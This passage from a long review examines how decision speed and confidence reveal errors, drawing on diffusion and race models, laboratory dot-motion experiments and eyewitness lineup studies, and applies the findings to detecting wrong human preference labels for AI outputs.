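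This simple picture assumes that the totals can only grow. Fetsch and colleagues note that the link between time and lead no longer holds if evidence for one option also counts against the other, so that the totals can fall. In the extreme case, whatever raises one total lowers the other by the same amount, so the loser's total always mirrors the winner's and the race is a diffusion model again. Theorists therefore usually assume that the noise in the two totals is independent or only partly opposed. *dynConfiR*, a software package for fitting confidence models (Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch, 2026), offers noise correlations of 0 and −0.5, mainly because exact formulas exist for those values.

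Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, combined the race with elapsed time. In their model, a person learns from experience how often each combination of losing total and decision time goes with a correct answer. A loser that is far behind is a better sign early in the decision than late. Hellmann and colleagues' version for fitting data is easier to write down:

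confidence = w₁ × L + w₂ / √T + w₃ × L / √T

L is the distance between the losing total and its boundary, T is the decision time, and the three weights sum to 1. When w₁ = 1, the formula gives Vickers's balance of evidence.

When confidence depends on decision time as well as evidence, fast errors tend to be more confident. These models also predict that people are more confident in their errors on easy comparisons than on hard ones, because strong evidence speeds up all choices, including the rare wrong ones, and speed raises confidence. If preference labels worked this way, a developer who used low confidence to find mistakes would tend to miss the ones that a second rater would find most obvious.

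### Evidence that arrives after the choice

A person who presses a button may realise a moment later that it was the wrong one. Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer's two-stage dynamic signal detection model (2DSD), published in 2010, allows for this. The choice works as in the diffusion model, but evidence keeps arriving for a further time τ after the choice, and confidence depends on how strongly the final total supports that choice.

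At the moment of choice, that support is a, whether the choice is right or wrong. During the extra time, the drift adds vτ to it on average if the choice was correct and takes vτ away if it was an error. With a boundary of 1, a drift of 1 and half a time unit of extra evidence, the support averages 1.5 after a correct choice and 0.5 after an error, with a standard deviation of 0.71 in both cases. Confidence then separates errors from correct choices with an AUC of:

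AUC = Φ( v √(2τ) ) = Φ(1) = 0.84

Response time has an AUC of 0.5 for the same choices because drift and boundary are fixed. Under 2DSD, confidence can therefore help identify errors even when response time can't. The extra evidence would outweigh the original evidence after 24% of errors but only 2% of correct choices, and the rater would then want to change her answer.

When the drift is fixed, confident errors take as long as doubtful ones, because the evidence that arrives after a choice doesn't depend on when the choice was made. This no longer holds in the earlier pool, which mixes easy comparisons (drift 2) with hard ones (drift 0.5). After an error on an easy comparison, the later evidence reduces the average support from 1 to 0, but after an error on a hard one, it reduces the support only to 0.75. Confident errors are therefore mostly errors on hard comparisons, which take longer.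 In such a pool, 2DSD predicts that confident errors are slow, although confident correct choices are fast.

Calder-Travis and colleagues report two difficulties with the model. It links confidence to response time only through variation in drift, and this link is weaker than the one in people's reports. It also has difficulty explaining confidence when people state it and their choice in a single action, because that leaves no second stage for evidence to arrive in. Supporters can reply that people decide silently and check the decision before responding, so the recorded response time would include the checking.

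The extra evidence can come from delays in the nervous system. What a person sees just before she responds arrives too late to influence her choice, but it can still influence her confidence in it. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016) uses this delayed evidence to explain why people sometimes change direction while reaching for an answer. In its model fits for four people, the delayed evidence covered between 0.24 and 0.40 seconds. A rater reading four words a second would read fewer than two words in that time, so a second stage would matter for preference labels mainly if she went on reading or thinking before she stated her confidence.

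The form she works on could matter here. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports that changing what people could see after a choice changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If this holds for text, a form that keeps both outputs on the screen and asks for confidence after the choice should reveal more errors than one that records the choice and the confidence rating with a single click.

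Evidence processed after a choice helps raters detect errors only if it points to the right answer. The rater who firmly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital has a drift of 2 towards the output that names it. With the boundary and extra time used above, after she chooses that output, her support for it grows from 1 to 2 on average. If noise led her to choose Canberra instead, her support for that choice would shrink to 0 on average, and she would report doubt about a factually correct label.

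### Adding visibility and elapsed time

Two later models keep the second stage and add further sources of confidence. Their names are dynWEV, for "dynamical weighted evidence and visibility", and dynaViTE, for "dynamical visibility, time, and evidence". Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, introduced dynaViTE as an extension of dynWEV, which they had developed earlier. With boundaries at +a and −a and a starting point of 0, its formula is:

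confidence = ( w × E + (1 − w) × V ) / (T + τ)^λ

E is the support for the chosen option at the end of the second stage, exactly as in 2DSD.

V, the "visibility" total, is a running total of signs that the decision is easy, which don't indicate which option is right. In a visual experiment, a person may feel surer after noticing that an image was bright or stayed on the screen for a long time. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that visibility could more generally mean reliability. For example, a rater might notice that she knows the topic well, which favours neither output. In their fits, V grows at an average rate equal to the size of the drift, so it rises quickly on easy comparisons even if the choice was wrong.

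The weight w sets how much E counts relative to V. T is the decision time and τ the extra time, so the denominator contains all the time spent on accumulation. The exponent λ sets how strongly that time reduces confidence. When λ is 0, time has no direct effect. When it is 1, confidence depends on the average rate at which E and V have grown. Several other models are special cases:

| Model | Weight on evidence (w) | Extra time (τ) | Exponent on time (λ) |
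|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from decision time alone | 1 | none | 0.5 |
| 2DSD | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 2DSD+ | 1 | yes | free |
| dynWEV | free | yes | 0 |
| dynaViTE | free | yes | free |

The next table shows what each addition does in the pool of easy and hard comparisons. It uses the average evidence and decision time for each kind of choice, with a boundary of 1 and half a unit of extra time. In dynWEV and dynaViTE, w is 0.5, and in dynaViTE, λ is also 0.5. The scales are arbitrary, so only differences within a column matter.

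| | 2DSD | dynWEV | dynaViTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Correct, hard | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Wrong, easy | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wrong, hard | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

In 2DSD, the rater is least confident after errors on easy comparisons. When confidence also depends on visibility, she is more confident after errors on easy comparisons than on hard ones, because she can tell that the comparison was easy. Experiments have found both patterns. Fetsch and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, since evidence that arrives after the choice can lower confidence in easy errors only if people report confidence later than the choice. Hellmann and colleagues' visibility total allows people to be confident in easy errors even when evidence continues to accumulate after the choice.

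Without the division by time, dynWEV gives slow errors more confidence than fast ones on any one comparison, because V keeps growing while the rater deliberates. With a drift of 1 and the other settings as before, an average error has a confidence of 0.75 if the decision took 0.5 time units and 1.50 if it took 2 units. Dividing by time with a λ of 1 changes these values to 0.75 and 0.60. Hellmann and colleagues found that the fitted versions of 2DSD and dynWEV produced considerably slower confident errors than people did, and that including time reduced the gap.

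The model divides evidence by time rather than subtracting time from it because the best possible confidence judgement has that form. Calder-Travis and colleagues also note that subtraction can make the confidence variable negative. If a rater holds 1 unit of evidence for her choice and subtracts 0.3 for every unit of time, the variable is −0.2 after 4 units, which would mean that she is choosing the output she believes to be worse. A subtractive rule would need a limit to prevent this, but division can only bring the value close to 0, where the choice is a guess.

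The formula assumes that people know exactly how much time has passed. In simulations, Hellmann and colleagues replaced the true time with a noisy estimate and found that moderate noise barely changed the predictions. They did not simulate interruptions, such as a rater answering a message halfway through a comparison. An interruption like that would lengthen the recorded response time without necessarily affecting her confidence.

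In dynaViTE, only E depends on whether a particular choice was right. V and the time taken indicate how hard the comparison was, which helps find wrong labels when difficulty varies but adds noise when it is constant. In the 2DSD example with a drift of 1, confidence had an AUC of 0.84. Giving half the weight to a visibility total with the same amount of noise lowers the AUC to 0.70 among choices that took the average time, 0.76 units. A rater's confidence can therefore contain real information about her own error but still be a weak signal, because other impressions dilute it.

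These formulas don't directly give the number a rater enters on a form. The models assume that she compares her inner confidence with a set of thresholds. For example, she reports 4 out of 5 if her confidence falls between the third and fourth thresholds. Thresholds differ between people, so one rater's 4 may reflect less support than another's 3. Calder-Travis and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the order of each person's own reports. A developer could do the same by flagging each rater's least confident labels instead of setting one cut-off for everyone, though this would flag as many labels from a careful rater as from a careless one.

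## Laboratory experiments on error speed and confidence

Psychologists test accumulation models by asking people to repeat one simple visual judgement hundreds or thousands of times. The experimenter knows the right answer, controls the difficulty and can put people under time pressure. These experiments have produced both fast and slow errors, sometimes from the same person under the same instructions. When asked, people usually report less confidence in their slow answers, but they make some errors quickly and with high confidence.

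### Fast and slow errors from one person

Ratcliff and Rouder showed three students squares made of 4,096 pixels and asked whether each square was bright or dark. Three quarters of the pixels were grey. The rest were black or white, and the share of white pixels among them took one of 33 values from 0% to 100%. Each student made 8,160 judgements over ten sessions, alternating between blocks of 204 judgements that emphasised speed and blocks of 204 that emphasised accuracy. In speed blocks, the screen showed "too slow" after any response slower than 550 milliseconds. In accuracy blocks, it showed "bad error" after a wrong answer to one of the brightest or darkest squares.

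A computer picked each square from a bright group or a dark group, and the two groups overlapped. A square with 62.5% white pixels came from the bright group about 71% of the time, so the best answer, "bright", was wrong the other 29% of the time. Even a perfect observer would have named the correct group for only about 75% of all squares. When Ratcliff and Rouder compare error times with correct times, they therefore count an answer as an error if it was less likely to be right for that square.

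Under speed emphasis, responses took about 400 milliseconds however obvious the square was. Under accuracy emphasis, they took between 500 and 900 milliseconds, and errors were fast on obvious squares but slow on unclear ones. The times for one student, K.R., show the pattern:

| Squares | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious (K.R. right more than 95% of the time) | about 450 ms | 350–400 ms |
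| Unclear (K.R. right 50–90% of the time) | 750–850 ms | 900–1,000 ms |

K.R.'s errors went from fast to slow without any change in instructions, but an average over all squares would hide this. Suppose K.R. misjudged 3% of 1,000 obvious squares and 30% of 1,000 unclear ones, with response times in the middle of the ranges above. Errors would average 898 milliseconds and correct answers 597. Because 300 of the 330 errors would come from unclear squares, slow answers would be wrong more often across the whole set. A rule that flagged slow answers would still miss the 30 errors on obvious squares, which a second person would find easiest to correct.

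Ratcliff and Rouder reproduced these times with a diffusion model in which the instructions changed only the distance between the boundaries. Depending on the student, the boundaries were 1.9 to 2.5 times as far apart when the instructions stressed accuracy as when they stressed speed. Three other students judged whether squares were mostly red or green, and whether two squares were equally bright. Their error times differed from their correct times in similar ways. The experiments show that one person can produce both patterns, but six students are too few to show how common this is.

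### Five levels of time pressure

Most experiments compare only two sets of instructions, such as "be fast" and "be accurate". *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* (Rafiei and Rahnev, 2021) used five, from "extremely fast" to "extremely slow", each with a different penalty for response time. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgements about whether a striped patch, visible for 33 milliseconds, tilted left or right. The patches also had five levels of contrast, which made some harder to judge than others.

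Five people could not answer quickly enough at the "extremely fast" level, and the main analysis leaves them out. Including them gave very similar results. The other 15 took 277 milliseconds on average at that level and were right roughly 53% of the time, only slightly above chance. Their errors were 13 milliseconds faster than their correct answers. At the "fast" level, errors were 38 milliseconds faster. As the time pressure eased further, the gap shrank and then reversed, and errors were 51 milliseconds slower at the "extremely slow" level.

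Rafiei and Rahnev offer an explanation for each part of this curve. Under extreme time pressure, people are nearly guessing, and a guess takes the same time whether it is right or wrong. Under slightly less pressure, people may set a different deadline on each trial. An early deadline leaves less time to process the patch, so the resulting errors are fast. Without time pressure, harder trials take longer and produce more errors, so errors are slower on average.

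The standard diffusion model failed to fit these data, even with the varying drift and varying starting point that psychologists added to explain error speed. When Rafiei and Rahnev let time pressure change only the boundary and contrast change only the drift, the fitted model predicted gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between errors and correct answers in almost every condition. Part of the problem is an assumption in popular fitting software that the starting point varies by a constant fraction of the boundary. In simulations with that assumption, moving the boundary changed the size of the gap but never changed whether errors or correct answers were faster.

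The gap can change direction if the starting point varies by the same absolute amount at every boundary, as in the earlier example, where the starting point was always 0.5 from the middle while the boundary moved from 0.75 to 2. But at the very near boundaries needed for the "extremely fast" level, the evidence total would sometimes start beyond a boundary, so the person would have decided before seeing anything. Even when Rafiei and Rahnev allowed this, the model reproduced only the rough shape of the curve.

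The model did not reproduce two other results in any simulation. Relative to their average, response times were least spread out at an intermediate level of pressure. Their skew, which measures how far a few very slow answers stretch the distribution, was also smallest at an intermediate level. Rafiei and Rahnev acknowledge that such a brief image may not supply the steady evidence that the model assumes. They did not test versions of the model with fast guesses or falling boundaries.

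Rafiei and Rahnev then fitted the model to each condition separately, so that all its parameters could vary. The estimated drift rose as time pressure eased, and in standardised terms it changed slightly more than the boundary did (2.89 against 2.45). If the change in drift is real, time pressure makes raters gather poorer evidence as well as stop sooner, and their errors will be harder to predict with a model that changes only their caution. Rafiei and Rahnev are unsure whether these estimates correspond to separate mental processes.

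A 51-millisecond gap between errors and correct answers can be reliable across people and still be little help in judging whether a single answer is wrong. If response times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, errors that much slower on average would give response time an AUC of only about 0.55 for detecting them.

### Who decides when to answer

Calder-Travis and colleagues showed that errors can be fast or slow depending on who ends the decision. They asked 48 people which of two flickering clouds of dots contained more dots on average. The number of dots in each cloud changed every 50 milliseconds. One cloud had 90 more dots on average, and this average difference was the same on every trial, so no trial was harder by design. Each count varied with a standard deviation of 220, so a single frame favoured the correct cloud only about 61% of the time.

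In half of the blocks, participants answered when they were ready. In the other half, the dots vanished at a random moment and participants had one second to answer. The researchers matched viewing times in the two conditions, and average response times were similar, at 2.08 and 2.19 seconds. Overall, participants chose correctly 77% of the time.

Errors were faster than correct choices when the experimenter set the viewing time (d = −0.87) and slower when participants chose when to answer (d = 0.52). The effect size d is the average difference in response time between errors and correct choices, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants, so it measures how consistent the effect was from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, errors were faster for about 81% of participants when the experimenter set the viewing time and slower for about 70%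 when participants set their own pace. A flag that relied on errors being slow would therefore have been wrong for about 30% of the participants who set their own pace.

When the experimenter ends the trial, a longer look provides more evidence. An ideal observer who added up every frame without internal noise would be right 72% of the time after 0.2 seconds, 90% after one second and 97% after two. Real participants were far less accurate, but they also did better with a longer look, so their errors came more often from short trials.

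When people choose when to answer, the selection effect exactly cancels this benefit in the basic diffusion model, because their slow decisions are the ones in which the evidence stayed mixed. So something else must have made the errors slow. Calder-Travis and colleagues point to drift that varies from trial to trial, for instance because attention wanders, or to a decision boundary that falls with time.

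Most raters choose when to answer, but some labelling platforms might limit the time for each comparison. If a platform made raters wait for a randomly timed signal before answering, their quickest labels could be the least reliable. This would not necessarily be true with a deadline, because raters could still decide before it.

However, errors aren't always slow when people or animals choose when to answer. In *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019) had humans and rats judge the direction of moving dots. Among trials of equal difficulty, slower decisions were less accurate in humans but more accurate in rats. Nguyen and Reinagel's simulations, which varied the starting point and the drift, suggest that the two species may accumulate evidence in the same way but differ in what varies from trial to trial. Human raters could differ from one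 another in this way too, so a developer would need checked labels to find out whether slow or fast answers are worse in a given group.

### Changes of pace after an error

An error can also affect the next response. Damaso, Williams and Heathcote (2020) studied this in two recognition memory experiments, under speed emphasis and accuracy emphasis. They distinguish "response-speed errors", which happen when a person decides too soon, from "evidence-quality errors", which happen when the evidence is poor. People slowed down after an error in conditions that produced more response-speed errors, and sped up after one in conditions that produced evidence-quality errors.

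The slowing makes sense if people respond to a hasty mistake by becoming more cautious. As Damaso and Williams explain, a more distant boundary reduces the effect of random variations in the evidence but slows the decision. A more distant boundary helps much less when the evidence on a trial is poor from the start.

In principle, a developer could use the time a rater spends on the next comparison as a further clue to whether the previous label is wrong. However, people can adjust to an error only if they notice it or somebody tells them. A rater who misses a factual mistake has no reason to change her pace. Boredom could also cause both an error and a run of quick answers, without one leading to the other.

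### Confidence and elapsed time

After each choice, Calder-Travis and colleagues asked participants to mark their confidence on an arc running from "Definitely wrong" through "Don't know" to "Definitely correct". Confidence fell clearly as response time increased when participants chose when to answer (d = −1.3), but showed no detectable change with response time when the experimenter set the viewing time (d = −0.13).

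Participants' confidence stayed flat as viewing time increased, even though their accuracy rose. This surprised the researchers, because earlier experiments had found that confidence rises when people get a longer look. When the researchers measured backwards from the response, evidence from just before the dots vanished affected choices as much as earlier evidence did. This counts against the explanation that participants made up their minds early and ignored the rest of the display.

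Calder-Travis and colleagues prefer the explanation that people lower their confidence too much as time passes. Lowering it makes sense when trials differ in difficulty. The average difficulty was constant in this experiment, yet participants seem to have lowered their confidence enough to cancel what they gained from additional evidence. Models with this excessive reduction best described an estimated 82% of people.

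The most successful single version of the model had a constant boundary and a fixed drift, and it was the best description of an estimated 77% of people. This version does not easily explain the slow errors in the same experiment, because under it errors should be as fast as correct choices. The researchers fitted it to confidence ratings alone, and their method of comparison tends to favour simple models. The result is therefore better evidence about how people use time to judge their confidence than about why their errors were slow.

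### A test that changes time but not accuracy

Slow decisions tend to be hard ones, so people could be less confident in them because of the difficulty rather than the time. Kiani and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Six people watched moving dots and judged whether the overall motion was up or down. They reported their choice and confidence with a single eye movement to one of two bars, and the landing point along the bar showed how sure they were.

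In the first experiment, people were less confident when they answered more slowly at the same motion strength, and also when the motion was weaker at the same response time. Errors took 13% to 65% longer than correct answers, depending on the person, and people were less confident in them.

In the second experiment, the researchers added a "reverse pulse" to half of the trials with the weakest motion, in which none or 3.2% of the dots moved together. During the pulse, the computer played the preceding frames backwards for 160 milliseconds. This was meant to cancel the evidence from those frames, so that the person would need more time to decide but would be just as likely to be right. None of the five participants reported noticing anything unusual.

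The pulse lengthened response times by 223 milliseconds on average. Accuracy on trials with 3.2% motion did not change detectably for any participant or in the combined data. Confidence fell significantly for four of the five participants, by about as much as expected from the longer response times.

This is good evidence that confidence can fall without an equal fall in accuracy, but the manipulation did not completely isolate time. Kiani and colleagues note that playing frames backwards can't cancel random activity in the brain, which keeps building up during the pulse. They also saw a slight trend towards lower accuracy. With 1,395 trials, they calculate that an observed drop of 4.5 percentage points would have been statistically significant. The experiment would therefore have missed a true drop of that size about half the time, and the true drop would have had to be about 6 points for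 an 80% chance of detection.

The small drop in accuracy is unlikely to explain all of the drop in confidence. In four of the five people, confidence fell by more than the usual relationship between accuracy and confidence would predict.

Conflicting evidence is harder to rule out as a cause of the lower confidence, because the dots moved toward the opposite answer for a sixth of a second. If people keep a separate total of the evidence for each option, as Kiani and colleagues' model assumes, some of the evidence from the reversed motion may have stayed in the losing option's total and made people less certain of their choice. A pause instead of reversed motion would have lengthened the decision without this problem.

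In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) made the motion of the dots more variable without favouring either direction. Both humans and monkeys decided faster and were more confident, although an accumulation model predicts that extra noise lowers accuracy. The higher confidence is consistent with people treating speed as a sign of an easy decision, but extra noise also produces more extreme evidence, which could raise confidence directly.

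These experiments make it likely that people use time, or something closely tied to it, when they judge their confidence. In preference labelling, a rater delayed by a long answer or a slow-loading page might report less confidence in a label that was just as likely to be right. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether their finding extends to more complex decisions that take longer.

### Fast and confident errors

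A developer who reviews only slow or doubtful labels will miss errors that are both fast and confident. Hellmann and colleagues examined such errors in their three experiments testing dynaViTE, the model in which confidence depends on evidence, visibility and elapsed time. High-confidence errors made up 1.17%, 2.68% and 2.36% of all responses. They were fast, but the fitted versions of the earlier models, 2DSD and dynWEV, predicted they would be slow.

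These small percentages are shares of all responses, including correct ones. If a quarter of all responses were wrong, high-confidence errors would make up 5% to 11% of the errors. Having so few of them makes it harder to estimate their speed precisely.

Kiani and colleagues found the same relationship across the whole range of confidence. All six participants were more confident in their faster errors. For five of the six, confidence fell as response time increased, at about the same rate for errors as for correct answers. Five of the six were also more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, as the researchers' model predicts.

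This pattern may depend on people reporting their choice and their confidence at the same moment. Kiani and colleagues expect it to weaken or even reverse if people have time to think again before stating their confidence.

### Evidence gathered after the choice

Researchers disagree about how much of a person's confidence comes from evidence she processes after making a choice. The answer affects when a developer should ask raters for their confidence, because a rater who keeps weighing the evidence may catch some of her own errors.

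Calder-Travis and colleagues studied this using the random changes in the number of dots. They worked out which frames came too late to influence the choice, which for the typical participant were those in the last 300 milliseconds before the response. But these late frames affected confidence more than earlier frames did, after controlling for response time (d = 0.90 for the difference).

An accumulation model explains why the earlier frames affect confidence less. Choices that take the same time have the same total evidence when they reach the boundary, so only evidence that arrives after that can make one choice feel better supported than another. When the experimenter ended the trial, there was no boundary to reach, and the earlier frames had a larger effect on confidence, as the model predicts.

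Delaying the confidence rating also seems to help people recognise their errors. Calder-Travis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a longer interval between choice and rating lowered confidence in errors but had little effect on confidence in correct choices. They also report that confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better when people are told to prioritise speed over accuracy, possibly because people take longer to rate rushed choices, which gives late evidence more time to affect the rating. Another possible reason is that people reduce their confidence more for elapsed time when an emphasis on accuracy slows their choices, which also reduces the effect of late evidence.

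Kiani and colleagues had people report their choice and confidence with a single eye movement, to prevent them from using late evidence. Confidence still varied with motion strength and time, so people don't need a second stage to feel more or less sure. The main results were the same when people reported their choice first and their confidence afterwards.

Recordings from the brain have provided evidence for both views. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that judged moving dots. Shortly before a monkey reported its choice, the neurons' activity already carried information about whether the choice was correct. The paper shows that this information could produce the patterns of confidence seen in humans. However, the monkey may already have made its decision by then, since it also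 needs time to start the movement.

Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, studied 24 people who had electrodes in their brains because of severe epilepsy. The patients judged whether dots were moving left or right and answered by moving a mouse to one of two circles. The researchers took the start of the mouse movement as the time of the decision. The movement started after 1.43 seconds on average, and the click came after 2.89 seconds. The patients then rated their confidence from 0 (sure they were wrong) to 100 (sure they were right).

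The researchers modelled data from 15 patients. For 13 of them, a model in which evidence kept accumulating after the decision fitted better than one in which it stopped. On average, the best fit used evidence from the first 0.3 seconds after the decision. Patients whose evidence accumulated for longer after the decision also gave confidence ratings that better separated errors from correct responses. This link is weaker support for continued accumulation than it may seem, because the length of the period is estimated from the model.

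Activity that looked like evidence accumulation peaked before the decision in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, and after the decision in the insula, a region deeper in the brain. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area was related to confidence before the decision, and activity in the insula was related to it afterwards. Both relationships remained when the researchers accounted for decision time. They conclude that accumulation both before and after a decision contributes to confidence.

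The recordings provide less evidence about how people detect errors. Only 6 of 102 recording sites responded differently to right and wrong choices, and the researchers based most of their analysis on correct choices. The dots also stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse, so the patients could see new evidence after deciding. This resembles a labelling form that leaves both outputs visible while the rater states her confidence.

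Experiments strongly support some contribution from late evidence, but it usually lasts only a few tenths of a second in these tasks. Any benefit for labelling will probably come from deliberate checking after the choice, which the dot experiments did not study.

### How well confidence separates errors from correct answers

Goueytes and colleagues report an AUC of 0.59 (standard error 0.02) for confidence. This means that if we picked one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about 41% of the time, counting half of any ties. The patients were faster and more confident when they were correct. Their accuracy, decision times and confidence ratings did not differ significantly from those of healthy people doing the same task.

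Calder-Travis and colleagues measured the same relationship with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, excluding ties in confidence, gamma is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer does. The average was 0.25, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62 if there were few ties, as one would expect with a continuous scale. The relationship was very consistent across participants (d = 2.0), but that doesn't make it strong enough to identify a particular error.

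Both values are much closer to chance than to perfect discrimination. In Calder-Travis and colleagues' experiment, this is partly because the average difference between the clouds never changed, so confidence could not achieve a higher AUC by separating easy trials from hard ones. Preference comparisons vary widely in difficulty, so confidence might reach a higher AUC there. A higher AUC would help to find hard comparisons, but it would not show that raters were better at recognising their own errors.

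None of these studies reports whether response time improves error detection once confidence is known, though some results bear on the question indirectly. When the experimenter set the viewing time in Calder-Travis and colleagues' experiment, participants were more accurate on longer trials but not more confident. Viewing time must therefore have contained information about accuracy that confidence did not.

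When people choose when to answer, their confidence already depends on time. If they lower it too much as time passes, response time could still help flag wrong labels, though in a surprising direction. This can be shown with Calder-Travis and colleagues' formula, which divides the evidence for a choice by 1 − γ + γt. Suppose γ is 0.5, the drift is 0.5 and the noise is 1 per unit of time.

| Evidence for the choice | Time | Confidence by the formula | Chance that the choice is correct |
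|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 88% |

The two choices feel equally certain, but the slower one is more likely to be correct because it has more evidence behind it. A developer who combined the two signals should therefore trust a slow label more than a fast one with the same confidence. This calculation assumes the drift is constant. If attention varies, slow answers also tend to come from moments of poor attention, which makes them less likely to be correct. Determining which effect is larger requires data that include choices, times and confidence together.

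There is better reason to expect that combining confidence with response time would improve the prediction of errors. In Calder-Travis and colleagues' experiment, late evidence, which usually favours the correct answer, affected confidence even after they accounted for response time. In Kiani and colleagues' experiment, people who answered equally fast were still more confident when the motion was stronger. Neither group calculated how well response time predicts errors with and without confidence, so the size of the gain is unknown.

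### Differences between dots and preference labels

In these experiments, people have no prior opinion about which cloud contains more dots, and they make errors mostly because the display, their perception or their attention is noisy. But a rater who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital has a stable reason for choosing the wrong output, and may choose it quickly and confidently. Experiments with random dots can't show how often false beliefs cause wrong labels, or whether raters hesitate at all when giving them.

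The other standards for a wrong label also don't apply when a task has a known right answer. A participant's answer about the direction of motion can't reflect a minority taste, and the experimenter doesn't ask whether participants would stand by their choice after reflection. A link between slow answers and perceptual errors therefore doesn't establish a link between slow answers and unstable preferences. Ratcliff and Rouder's overlapping groups of squares come closest to the problem, because the best available answer was often officially wrong, but each square still had a definite answer set by the computer.

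Raters also get less practice than laboratory participants, who can learn how long an easy decision takes by judging the same kind of display hundreds or thousands of times. Kiani and colleagues' model relies on this kind of learning. The raters in de Langis and colleagues' study judged ten comparisons each, on different subjects and with texts of different lengths, so they had little chance to learn how 60 seconds of deliberation relates to their accuracy. Rafiei and Rahnev also gave feedback after every answer, which raters seldom receive.

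Every display in these tasks takes about the same time to look at, so differences in response time mostly reflect the decision. When raters judge text, the differences also reflect the text's length, the rater's reading speed and how much the rater skips. A gap of 50 milliseconds between errors and correct answers would be too small to detect among these differences. The gap might be much larger in decisions that take a minute, but we can't learn how it grows from experiments where each decision takes a second or two.

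Researchers also remove some of the data that would matter most in labelling. Goueytes and colleagues excluded decisions that took longer than 2.5 seconds, 17% of the total, from their main analysis because the patients had probably lost concentration or been distracted by the hospital around them. This was reasonable in a study of brain activity during decisions, but a developer has to decide what to do with labels from distracted raters.

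## Response time and confidence in tests, quizzes and eyewitness identification

Police investigators, test developers and psychologists who study general knowledge have reasons to judge individual answers by how quickly or confidently people give them. Answers in these settings take seconds or even minutes, so they are a closer match to preference labelling than quick judgements about moving dots are. Very fast answers are among the most accurate in police lineups but among the least accurate in tests that don't matter to the people taking them.

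### The 10-to-12-second rule for eyewitnesses

In a photo lineup, a witness sees one suspect and several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent, and either picks someone or says that the culprit isn't there. Witnesses who pick the culprit usually do so faster than witnesses who pick somebody else, and in 2002 the psychologists David Dunning and Scott Perretta tried to turn this tendency into a rule. According to *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency* (Brewer, Caon and colleagues, 2006), Dunning and Perretta tried a series of cut-off times on data from four experiments to find the one that best separated right picks from wrong ones. It fell between 10 and 12 seconds in all four, and 87.1% of the picks made before it were right.

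Dunning and Perretta expected the rule to hold for other lineups too. They thought a witness with a good memory recognises the culprit automatically, which takes about the same time in any lineup. Only witnesses who have to compare the faces deliberately should slow down when the task gets harder. In accumulation models, however, a weaker memory lowers the drift, which delays both right and wrong picks, so the best cut-off should come later when the task is harder.

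The rule failed its first large test. In *Eyewitness Identification Accuracy and Response Latency*, Weber, Brewer and colleagues (2004) confirmed with 3,213 witnesses that correct picks are faster than wrong ones. But the best cut-off time ranged from 5 to 29 seconds across experiments, and it often separated the two poorly.

Brewer and colleagues then deliberately varied the difficulty. In one experiment, 238 people watched a video of a shoplifter and saw a lineup of eight photographs immediately, after 15 minutes or after 30 minutes. In another, 196 people saw lineups of 4, 8 or 12 photographs. The table shows the results for the shoplifter video from the first experiment and for a video of a car thief from the other.

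| Lineup | Mean time, right picks | Mean time, wrong picks | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifter, no delay | 17 s | 22 s | 13 s |
| Shoplifter, 15-minute delay | 26 s | 35 s | 36 s |
| Shoplifter, 30-minute delay | 23 s | 36 s | 35 s |
| Car thief, 4 photographs | 9 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| Car thief, 8 photographs | 17 s | 19 s | 8 s |
| Car thief, 12 photographs | 18 s | 33 s | 23 s |

Witnesses who picked correctly from 12 photographs took longer on average than witnesses who picked wrongly from 4. A fixed 10-second limit would therefore reject many correct picks from large lineups and accept many wrong picks from small ones.

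Picks made before the best cut-off were also less accurate than the rule predicted. With no delay, 54.5% of them were right, and with a 30-minute delay only 36.7% were. Speed was still somewhat informative, since only 32% and 29% of all picks in these two groups were right. Accuracy was low partly because half of the lineups did not contain the culprit, so every pick from them was wrong.

The individual cut-offs are uncertain, because each shoplifter group contained only about 40 picks and the researchers tried 50 cut-offs on them. In two of the three groups, even the best cut-off did not separate right from wrong picks at the usual level of statistical significance, before any correction for the number of cut-offs tried. The finding that the cut-off changes with overall speed is better established, because both research teams found it.

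Comparing two long AI outputs is like viewing a large lineup, because there is more to inspect before choosing. A developer who finds a useful time limit for short chat replies has no reason to expect the same limit to work for essays.

### Using confidence and speed together

Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence and Response Time as Indicators of Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, calculated accuracy separately for each band of response times instead of searching for a single limit. They showed people a 28-second video of a man spraying graffiti, had them play Tetris for five minutes, and then showed each person a lineup of six photographs. The culprit appeared in about half of the lineups. After choosing, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The final analysis included 890 people.

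A court wants to know how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty, so the researchers used this formula:

accuracy = correct picks / (correct picks + wrong picks / 6)

The wrong picks come from lineups without the culprit. The formula divides them by six because only one of the six people in a real lineup is a suspect. If a witness picks one of the five fillers, the police know at once that she is mistaken. Wrong preference labels can't be spotted this way, so the last column of the table counts all the wrong picks, without dividing by six.

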